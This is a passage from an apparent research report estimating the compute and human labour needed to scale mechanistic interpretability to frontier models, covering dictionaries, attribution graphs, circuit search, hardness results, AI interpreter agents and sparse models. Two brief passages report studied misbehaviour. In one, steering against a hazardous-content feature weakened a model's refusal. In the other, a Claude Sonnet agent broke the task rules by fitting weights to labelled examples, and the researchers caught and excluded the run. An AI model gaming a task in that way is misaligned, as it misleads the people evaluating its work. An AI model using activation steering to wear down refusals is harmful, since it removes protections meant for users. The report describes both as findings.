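A simple formula reproduces both estimates. Each feature has an encoder, a list of weights that reads the residual stream, and a decoder, with one list of weights for every layer the feature writes to. Each list is as long as the residual stream is wide. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer writes to all L and a feature in the last layer writes to one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. With F features and a residual stream of width d, the decoders have F × d × (L + 1)/2 parameters in total.

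Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass needs about twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the weights and their inputs. For T training tokens,

cost ≈ 6 × T × F × d × (L + 1)/2

This gives 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 2B model and 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 9B model, excluding the encoder, which would add 5 to 7%.

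The larger model has 3.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one (9.2 billion against 2.6 billion, though their names suggest a ratio of 4.5), yet its dictionary takes 18 times as much compute to train. The extra layers and width account for a factor of 2.5, and using more features and more text accounts for the other factor of 7.5. In both models, the dictionary has 33 times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions. If that ratio stays fixed as models grow, the number of features rises with L × d (layers times width), and the training compute per token rises with L² × d². A model's own parameter count rises with L × d², so the dictionary's training compute per token outgrows it by a factor that increases with the model's depth.

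Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it was unclear whether the computation needed for dictionaries grows faster than the model. No later work appears to have settled this, but the Gemma estimates allow a rough comparison. Google trained the 2B model on about 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on about 8 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.1 × 10²² and 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The dictionary would therefore take 1.2% as much computation as the smaller model and 1.6% as much as the larger one. By these estimates, the dictionary's computation grows slightly faster than the model's, but Anthropic chose the dictionary sizes, and there is no evidence that the two dictionaries would be equally accurate.

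Training a transcoder for a small model takes very little compute. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a transcoder for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, trained on 100 million tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for that run, or about one H100 hour.

### A dictionary for a frontier model

Suppose that a frontier model has 100 layers and a width of 16,000, and that its dictionary has 100 million features and trains on 50 billion tokens. All four numbers are guesses. For comparison, Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. The formula gives

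6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ × 16,000 × 50.5 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 13 million H100 hours, or 10,000 chips running for eight weeks. The formula doesn't use the model's parameter count, so the result is the same for a conventional model with this layout, which would have 300 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion.

Developers of the newest models rarely disclose how much computing they used. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The hypothetical dictionary would take about 5% of that. A company with enough computing to train the model could probably make the dictionary too, although it might need a new one for each new model.

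The FLOP count understates the difficulty, however. The decoder would have 81 trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 2,000 H100s, leaving none for the rest of the training run. Ameisen and colleagues also note that a cross-layer transcoder multiplies the network traffic per chip by the number of layers, compared with a set of separate single-layer transcoders. With 100 layers, network limits could easily keep the chips well below 50% efficiency.

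Storage is another constraint. Anthropic saves the model's activations to disk and shuffles them token by token, because training on unshuffled data gave significantly worse results. Saving the input and output of every MLP block for 50 billion tokens would take about 320 petabytes at two bytes per number. A team could generate and delete the data in batches, but the shuffling would be less thorough.

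Only a few hundred features are active on any token, but Anthropic's training code multiplies by the decoder weights of every feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that code which skipped the inactive features could reduce the FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or up to 50-fold in the hypothetical model. This would also remove the extra growth with depth. The encoder would still have to compute every feature to determine which are active. They had not implemented this change, and they expect that network traffic would then be more likely to limit the speed.

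The number of features needed is harder to estimate. The Haiku dictionary has three times as many features as the largest one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model and was trained on about five times as many tokens, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller dictionary. Nobody appears to have published how many features would bring Haiku's error down to that level. Anthropic increases training tokens almost in proportion to the number of features, so a dictionary with ten times as many features takes nearly 100 times as much compute to train. If the hypothetical model needed a billion features instead of 100 million, training its dictionary could take up to 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

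### The cost of one attribution graph

Once the dictionary exists, building a graph for a short prompt takes little compute. The software runs one backward pass through the original model for each active feature to find which earlier nodes contributed to it. These passes take most of the compute, so the total rises in proportion to the number of active features. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass covers more tokens, so the compute rises with the square of the prompt's length.

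The table shows the computation required for a trillion-parameter model with 235 active features per token, the figure for Haiku. The calculation uses two FLOP per parameter per token for each backward pass. This is an upper estimate because Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at the MLP blocks, and a pass that starts from an early feature covers only part of the model.

| Prompt length | Backward passes | FLOP | H100 hours |
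|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2,350 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.03 |
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 260 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 4.7 × 10²² | 26,000 |

The 13 million hours spent on the dictionary would be enough to generate about 5 million graphs for prompts of 100 tokens, but only about 500 for prompts of 10,000 tokens. With the shorter prompts, the dictionary therefore takes most of the compute unless an audit is enormous. Limiting the graph to a fixed number of nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues do for long prompts, makes the compute per graph grow in proportion to prompt length instead of its square. Even with short prompts, they evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts and gave the compute needed to generate them as the reason.

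### Searching the original model

Researchers who look for circuits among attention heads and MLP blocks don't need a dictionary, so R is zero and only c matters. The size of c depends on whether the search tests edges individually or estimates all their effects together.

ACDC tests edges individually, so it needs up to one run per edge, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. A model with 100 layers of 100 heads has about 151 million edges, counting each head's three inputs separately. If the search uses 100 prompts of 20 tokens and the model has a trillion parameters, one run over the prompts takes 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Finding one circuit by testing every edge would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 330,000 H100 hours.

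Gradient methods such as EAP-IG need the same number of runs however many edges the model has. With five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, EAP-IG takes about a dozen forward and backward passes. On the same model and prompts, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two minutes on one H100. The software must also score every edge, but that takes little computation compared with running the model.

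The faster search can make interpretation slower, though. Bhaskar and colleagues describe earlier automated methods as relying on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximation, and in the Pythia models EAP-IG's copying circuits were larger than ACDC's. A researcher then has to explain the extra edges or find out that they don't matter. When one circuit takes two minutes of computing and several hours of reading, it makes sense to use much more computing to find a smaller circuit. Two ways to do this are best-of-N sampling, which runs EAP-IG ten times, and edge pruning, which trains one adjustable number per edge. Edge pruning is manageable for heads, but for a dictionary the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features.

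### Regression instead of interventions

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which runs the model once on each example and records the activations, without interventions or backward passes. It then uses lasso regression to predict each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. The lasso penalizes the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and the method treats the components that still have weights as connected to the one being predicted.

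The time this takes grows in proportion to

M × K(K − 1)/2 × d² / √ε

where M is the number of examples, K is the number of places in the model at which the researchers record activations, d is the number of values at each place, and ε is how far from the best solution the regression may stop. The length of the prompts doesn't appear. EAP-IG's cost does rise with length, because its extra passes through the model process every token. Yin and colleagues therefore prove that CircuitLasso is cheaper once prompts are long enough. For prompts much shorter than d, the threshold in tokens is

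K(K − 1) / (24 × S × (2 + w) × √ε)

where S is the number of layers and w is how many times wider the MLP blocks are than the residual stream. With w = 4, ε = 0.01 and two recording places per layer, the threshold is about 3 tokens for GPT-2 small and 28 for a 100-layer model. With ε = 0.0001, the 100-layer threshold is 276 tokens. These figures are only rough, since such bounds leave out constant factors, but they suggest that the advantage shrinks with depth if researchers record every layer.

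In practice the time saved was moderate. On 17 small benchmark models with known circuits, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average and EAP-IG took 49.1. CircuitLasso's circuits averaged 3.2 wrong or missing edges, compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG. A version of CircuitLasso that allowed nonlinear relationships made slightly fewer errors (2.8) but was slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

Yin and colleagues also report a larger saving on bigger models, but for the easier task of finding features that make a classifier guess someone's profession from their gender. CircuitLasso was 7 times faster than SHIFT, an intervention-based method, on Pythia-70M, 8 times faster on Gemma 2 2B and 8.5 times faster on Gemma 2 9B, where it took 107 seconds instead of 908. These times exclude the manual work of interpreting the features. CircuitLasso also ranked features at only one layer here, so the times don't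 show how long it would take to trace a circuit through a 9-billion-parameter model. Their only feature circuit spanning several layers is in GPT-2 small.

Finding circuits in a very large feature dictionary would be hard because the computation needed to connect two layers grows with the square of the number of features per layer. With a million features per layer, there are a trillion possible connections between adjacent layers.

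Because the method never changes anything inside the model, it also finds connections that are only correlations. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for "-self" words such as "himself" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences in the training data. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. A researcher would have to test the links with interventions, which would use some of the computing the method saves.

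### What the hardness proofs cover

All these methods are heuristics, and none guarantees the smallest circuit. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so checking every subset is impossible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks with no attention. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a reasonable time. Many of them stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued in a 2023 conference talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, that the problem would stay hard even if every practical obstacle to studying a network disappeared.

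*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of why the search is difficult. A network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₂. It combines the outputs of its parts with XOR, which cancels out two equal values. One part outputs x₂ and two others each output x₁, so together the three give the right answer. Removing any one part gives a wrong answer for some inputs, so a search that removes parts one at a time keeps all three. Removing both x₁ parts leaves a correct circuit with a single part.

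How much computing a search needs depends on the guarantee the researcher wants. Hadad and colleagues, partly building on Adolfi and colleagues, count how many times a search must check whether a circuit is still faithful. Finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part takes a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, or about 27 checks for a graph of 151 million edges. The binary search that Tigges and colleagues used on the Pythia models gives this weaker guarantee. Ensuring that every part is individually indispensable can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ for the same graph. At 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP each, those checks would take about 180,000 times as much computing as training Grok 4. Even then, the circuit could contain two parts that can be removed together but not separately, as in the toy example.

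These worst-case results apply to trained models only in a limited way. A problem counts as intractable if some networks make it hard, and those may be networks that training would never produce. In practice, researchers find small circuits that work, and they don't need the smallest one to understand a behaviour. But the toy example has parallels in real models. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, researchers would only need to try removing parts one at a time to show that it contains no smaller faithful circuit. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the right name's score, suggest that this condition can fail. The proofs don't show that finding useful circuits in a frontier model is infeasible, but they do mean that researchers can't expect a general guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible. Any excess size adds to the labour of explaining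 the circuit.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) concerns the accuracy of dictionaries. Its method takes a sentence, builds a continuous region of activations that covers versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in, and computes a guaranteed upper limit on how far the dictionary can depart from the model within that region. For GPT-2 small, the paper found a substantial gap at every layer, with larger gaps in later layers. Retraining one dictionary with this limit as part of the objective reduced the limit by about 90%.

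Another test measured how stable the active features are when the input is reworded. Replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2's dictionary among the top 20 at the worst layer. A full paraphrase left about 2. Some of this change may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, keeping about 16 of the 20 after a one-word replacement.

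Their guarantees hold for one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the region verified at each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the verified region was about five times too small. Reliable explanations could therefore take more computing, both to train more robust dictionaries and to build several graphs for one behaviour if paraphrases activate different features.

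## Lowering the cost with AI interpreters and sparser models

The projections so far assume that people will keep doing most of the explaining and that developers will keep training models without regard to how readable they are. Either assumption could be wrong. Researchers have built AI agents (language models that plan, run code and act on the results) to label features and explain circuits, which could cut t, the time a person spends on each node. Other researchers train or write models with small circuits, which would cut s.

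### Labelling features with an agent

The simplest way to label a feature automatically is to ask a language model, in a single call, to describe the pattern in text that strongly activates the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) argues that such labels often fail on counterexamples. Its system, InterpAgent, treats a label as a hypothesis to test.

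The agent starts with one or more candidate descriptions of a feature. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. It runs all 24 through the model and records the activations. It scores the description on seven measures, such as how far apart the two groups' activations are and whether a language model can use the description to pick out the activating texts. The agent ranks the candidates, looks at where they do worst and writes a revised description. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best description no longer changes. If two descriptions with different meanings do equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings.

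For one feature in Google's Gemma-2 models, the label generated in one call was "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology. Prompts that fit this label activated the feature no more than control prompts did. The agent revised the label to informal French in discussions of technology, and prompts that fit the new label activated the feature about 2.5 standard deviations more than controls did.

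The loop would probably also have caught the addition feature that Anthropic's researchers mislabelled as detecting any sum ending in 5. At most a fifth of such sums activate it, so about ten of the 12 test prompts would have failed.

The overall results are weaker than these examples. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each comparison included up to five descriptions, the original and four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. By that standard, the two stronger models gained almost nothing from the loop, and GPT-4o mini's first attempt was better than its average revision. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been a fairer test.

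The labels are cheap. On 26 features, InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini used 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and about three minutes per feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also project the cost for a stronger model, GPT-5.4, from list prices. Their projection is probably too low, because the same method gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured. The last row of the table corrects for this. The totals are for 30 million features, the number in the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary.

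| Method | Cost per feature | 30 million features |
|---|---|---|
| One call, GPT-4o mini (measured) | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini (measured) | $0.0061 | $183,000 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (published projection) | $0.124 | $3.7 million |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (corrected projection) | $0.41 | $12 million |

Labelling 30 million features at three minutes each would take two months with 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel. Like training the dictionary, this would be a one-off cost, because a label can be reused in every graph where the feature appears. Labelling the hypothetical frontier dictionary of 100 million features would cost $41 million at the corrected price. Training that dictionary would take about 13 million H100 hours, or $26 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so thorough labelling could cost more than training. An auditor could instead label only the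 features that appear in the graphs of interest, which would cost at most about $22 for a graph of 55 nodes.

Sorting features into groups is another slow manual step. Probe prompting, the method in the LessWrong post and in Birardi and Paulo's paper, automates it. It runs short prompts about particular concepts through the model, records how each feature responds, and uses fixed rules to group features that respond similarly. Each group is still a hypothesis about what its features do.

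### Why a label is not a checked explanation

A label describes the texts that activate a feature. To explain a behaviour, a researcher also needs to know how the feature affects later features and the output. Only an intervention can test these effects. InterpAgent can intervene by raising or lowering a feature's activation, but this step is optional and by default does not count towards the ranking of descriptions.

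In one safety example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked the agent to find features related to hazardous content such as explosives, and it found a candidate. When the agent strongly pushed the activations of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in the direction opposite to this feature, the model's refusal of a prompt on that topic weakened. The model still refused an unrelated illicit request and followed harmless instructions. This is evidence that the feature contributes to refusal, but they tested only a handful of prompts.

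### Agents that explain circuits

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder job in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The agent receives a circuit that researchers have already found, along with examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and has to explain what each component does and what task the circuit performs.

To score the answers, the researchers needed circuits whose workings they already knew, so they used 84 small transformers from an existing benchmark. These were made by compiling short programs, such as ones that sort a list or count tokens, into transformers and then training new models to follow the same internal steps. The circuits have 163 components in total, just under two each on average. The researchers traced each component back to a step in the program, described its role and assigned it one of five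 types.

The agent HyVE, from Khan and colleagues, examines one component at a time. It writes code to observe the component's activity, proposes a role, and then designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
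|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component type correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuit's task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Self-hosted |

An agent that always guessed the most common type would be right 44% of the time, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored under 0.6.

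Human raters reviewed a sample of 17 components and found that almost all of the three commercial models' hypotheses followed from what the models had observed. Most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code crashed, often because of mismatched array shapes or misused library functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran, but its experiments often did not show whether the hypothesis was right.

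For example, one small model computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x". Its last attention head averages over all earlier positions equally. An agent claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions and proposed to test this by disabling the head and checking whether the output changed with the fraction. It would change under either account, so the test could show that the head matters but not how it works.

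The benchmark scores depend little on whether an agent tested its claims. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and by only 0.01 for the other two models. Claude Code, a general coding agent they ran on 31 of the circuits, identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. Yet it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model under study and inferred the task from the examples. A plausible guess can therefore score as well as a tested explanation, and readers can't tell from the final description alone whether it was tested.

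Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. They chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand. Five are heads that carry the numbers to the last position, either as the main route or as backups. Four others look important, mostly because their outputs point towards the right answer, but removing any one of them has little or no effect on accuracy.

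Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten correctly and two partially. In one case it first proposed that a head was one of the main heads carrying the third number, but disabling the head made no difference. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by disabling it together with two other heads. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partially right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the best descriptions on the small circuits, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that matched the answer for a cause of the answer.

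The Gemini result shows that success on small artificial circuits does not guarantee success on a real one. But one circuit of ten components is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and newer models may do better.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with testing agents on famous circuits. The usual test is whether an agent reproduces a published human analysis. An agent can pass by recalling the publication or picking up on superficial cues, and it can lose marks for a correct finding that the human analysis missed. Khan and colleagues excluded the indirect object task because its circuit is widely known. In a frontier model there is usually no published answer to recall, so scores on famous circuits may overstate how well an agent would do there.

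### What checking costs

HyVE's costs work out to $0.21 to $0.91 per component, including its experiments. At the higher price, a 55-node graph would cost about $50, and a circuit with 3,900 heads, the number projected for copying in a trillion-parameter model, would cost about $3,500. Running the interventions on a model that size would add little to the cost. One intervention on 100 prompts of 20 tokens takes about eight seconds on an H100, so testing every pair of nodes in a 55-node graph would take a little over three hours.

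Human review accounts for the larger share of the effort. Suppose a researcher takes three minutes to explain a node unaided and one minute to review an agent's explanation and the experiment behind it. If the researcher has to redo one explanation in five unaided, the average time per node falls from 3 minutes to 1.6. The times are invented, but one in five is Claude's rate of incomplete answers on the Llama circuit. In the worked example from the start of the report, the 275 hours spent on successful explanations would fall to 147.

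Agents might save more time by filtering out failures, which raise the total in that example to 1,100 hours. If an agent could recognise and discard hopeless graphs, people would review only the successes, and the total would be 147 hours. Current agents don't do this reliably. HyVE, for example, keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation when it runs out of attempts.

These savings would apply to deployed models, provided the auditor has access to the weights. They reduce t and the effort spent on failed attempts, but they don't make circuits smaller. They also wouldn't help with prompts where the crucial step lies in an error node.

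### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every part of the residual stream. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, so each neuron ended up with only a few connections.

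They then took a sparse and a dense model with similar overall performance and pruned each on a set of simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. Disabling a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. As with attribution graphs, more accurate circuits needed more edges.

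A 16-fold reduction in s would offset a 130-fold increase in the number of parameters, given the exponent of 0.57 from the two-point Pythia fit. This assumes that the size ratio between sparse and dense circuits holds as models grow, which the comparison at a single level of performance can't show.

Each component of a sparse model may also take less time to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense Pythia-70M.

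Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried their feature-finding software on one of OpenAI's sparse models. It found two of the four neurons that Gao's team had identified by hand as closing quotation marks in Python code. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that this took under two minutes, compared with about a day of a researcher's work for the manual analysis. However, they had told the software to compare 16 categories of code, including strings in single and double quotes. The manual analysis also covered a whole circuit, not just a list of neurons.

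Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Multiplying the estimated training compute of Grok 4 by 100 gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The model that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used is about the size of GPT-2 small. It has 12 layers and would have about 150 million weights if none were zero (calculated from its dimensions, without the vocabulary).

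Developers are therefore unlikely to replace a commercial model with a sparse one, but Gao's team also tested a way to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model along with linear maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the sparse and dense models. They trained these to predict text well even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to test it in the dense one.

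This would make the sparse model a kind of replacement model. Like other replacement models, it could explain the original only where the two compute the same thing, so a sparse model much weaker than the original couldn't explain the abilities it lacks.

### Building named concepts into a model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take a less drastic approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with an extra module between its last layer and its output that splits the final activations into three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns, and a remainder. Each possible output token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, so a researcher can see which concepts raised it.

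The penalty is much smaller than for sparse weights. The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B scored within roughly 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Madsen and colleagues also tested an extrapolation, which nobody appears to have done for circuit size. They trained a series of smaller models, fitted curves to the results and predicted how the 8B model would do. Their main curve predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic scales predicted about 2.25, an error about four times as large.

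They did the same for four measures of interpretability, using one curve based on total training compute and another based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
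| Share of the output score from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top words (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the measures came out close to both predictions. Madsen and colleagues describe the fourth, overlap, as better than predicted, but that is true only for the first curve. The second curve fitted the small models better, and the 8B model did two and a half times worse than it predicted. Both curves are reasonable fits to the same small models, yet their predictions for overlap differ by a factor of 3.5, even though the researchers controlled the whole series and measured every model in the same way. The Pythia circuit data are much sparser and less uniform, and the projection from them extends much further.

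All four measures improved with scale in the smaller models, but none measures circuit size. The module acts after the last layer, so it shows which concepts contributed to an output but not how the earlier layers produced those concepts. In the Dallas example, it might show that a concept for Austin raised the score of "Austin", but it would not show the step through Texas in the earlier layers. The share of 0.876 also includes the unnamed concepts, which someone would still have to label.

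Steerling's design therefore saves labelling time at the final step but leaves the rest of the circuit as large as before. It also has to be built in from the start of training, so it can't help with models that companies have already deployed. Steerling's training run took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 6,600 times less than the estimate for Grok 4.

### Transformers written by agents

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) ask a coding agent to write a transformer's weights in code, without any training, and to give it a structure that people can understand. They measure how well the transformer does a task and let the agent revise it 30 to 50 times.

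With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The agent usually found a correct model early and then spent the remaining rounds shrinking it. The smallest fully accurate model had a median of 166 parameters.

One of these models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor, and repeats this until the second number is zero. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), so the answer is 12. The network does each step with a block of three simple units, which it repeats 1,000 times.

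Mehta and colleagues tested how readable the models were with a method that could also check explanations of other networks. One session of Opus 5.5 described a finished model in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from that description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models reached 100% accuracy, but so did models written without any description, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a description was good. Size is more informative. The rebuilt models had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while the models written without a description had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions had evidently captured how the originals worked.

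The 34 Opus runs, which also covered four language tasks, cost $449, or about $13 each. The whole project cost about $17,500, most of it for models that predict brain activity.

The agents needed checking here too. In one run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent fitted the weights to the labelled examples, which the rules forbade. The researchers detected this by rerunning the code on altered data to see whether the weights changed, and they excluded the run.

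On tasks with no known algorithm, the method does much worse. The models for language tasks had about 190,000 parameters, and the best one for judging sentiment relied on 1,515 handwritten word patterns. When judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the models did worse than always giving the most common answer.

So far, the method produces tiny circuits only for problems that people already know how to solve, and it doesn't explain existing models. Mehta and colleagues suggest as future work that an agent could write a readable network that approximates an opaque one. A researcher would then have to show that the two networks work the same way inside, since many networks can give the same answers on test prompts.

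## How many circuits are needed and what the total comes to

In the formula for researcher hours, the term with the least evidence behind it is N, the number of prompts or behaviours to explain. Nobody appears to have counted the things a large model can do.

### Prompts, tasks and behaviours

A prompt is a single input, such as the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A task is a family of prompts that a person has grouped under one description, such as finding the indirect object. A behaviour is something the model does across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests, and need not match any task a researcher has defined. Attribution graphs explain prompts, and most circuits made of attention heads explain tasks, but people's concerns about a model are usually about its behaviours.

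Nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's behaviours, because the model acquired them in training and a list written by hand would contain only those that someone had thought of. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an attempt to find behaviours automatically in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The researchers grouped passages of ordinary text on which the model's activations or gradients were similar, then searched for the circuit behind each group. This produced thousands of circuits, nearly all of them unlabelled. Some groups that looked like one behaviour contained more than one. In one group, the model continued sequences, for example by predicting 4 after "A3 … A". The circuit combined general features for the next item in a sequence with several narrow features that each recognised a particular repeated pattern.

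*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers a theory of how many circuits might need explaining. It treats a model's abilities as discrete skills, which the model learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the kth most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(1 + α). The share of uses outside the n most common skills then shrinks roughly as n^−α, so halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills. If α is 0.5, that means four times as many circuits to explain, and if α is 0.1, about 1,000 times as many. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skill frequencies follow such a power law, with an exponent that matches how fast the loss of language models falls with size. Loss falls slowly, which points to a small α and a very long tail of rare skills.

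The theory also implies that N grows with the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that a larger model does better because it has room for more skills, although repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters and there is enough text, the number of skills grows in proportion to the parameter count. That is an exponent of 1, compared with 0.57 for circuit size in the two-point Pythia fit.

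The closest thing to a published count comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he expects a model to contain "millions" of circuits. He does not explain how he reached that figure or estimate the labour involved.

One circuit may not be enough even for a task that researchers have already defined. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as indirect object sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it also worked on other variants of the same task. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what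 a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

One well-chosen circuit may cover both variants in 129 of the 136 pairs, but it may also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of each model's edges, about 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, and showed that a circuit that large can hold more than one mechanism. They searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, whereas the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher with one faithful circuit may therefore have two or more mechanisms to explain.

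### Components that serve several tasks

The total would be lower if models reused the same components across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the worst case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and a full set of circuits is no easier to understand than the model itself. As evidence against this, the paper compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In the other, it names the colour of an object in a list, such as the pencil when the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

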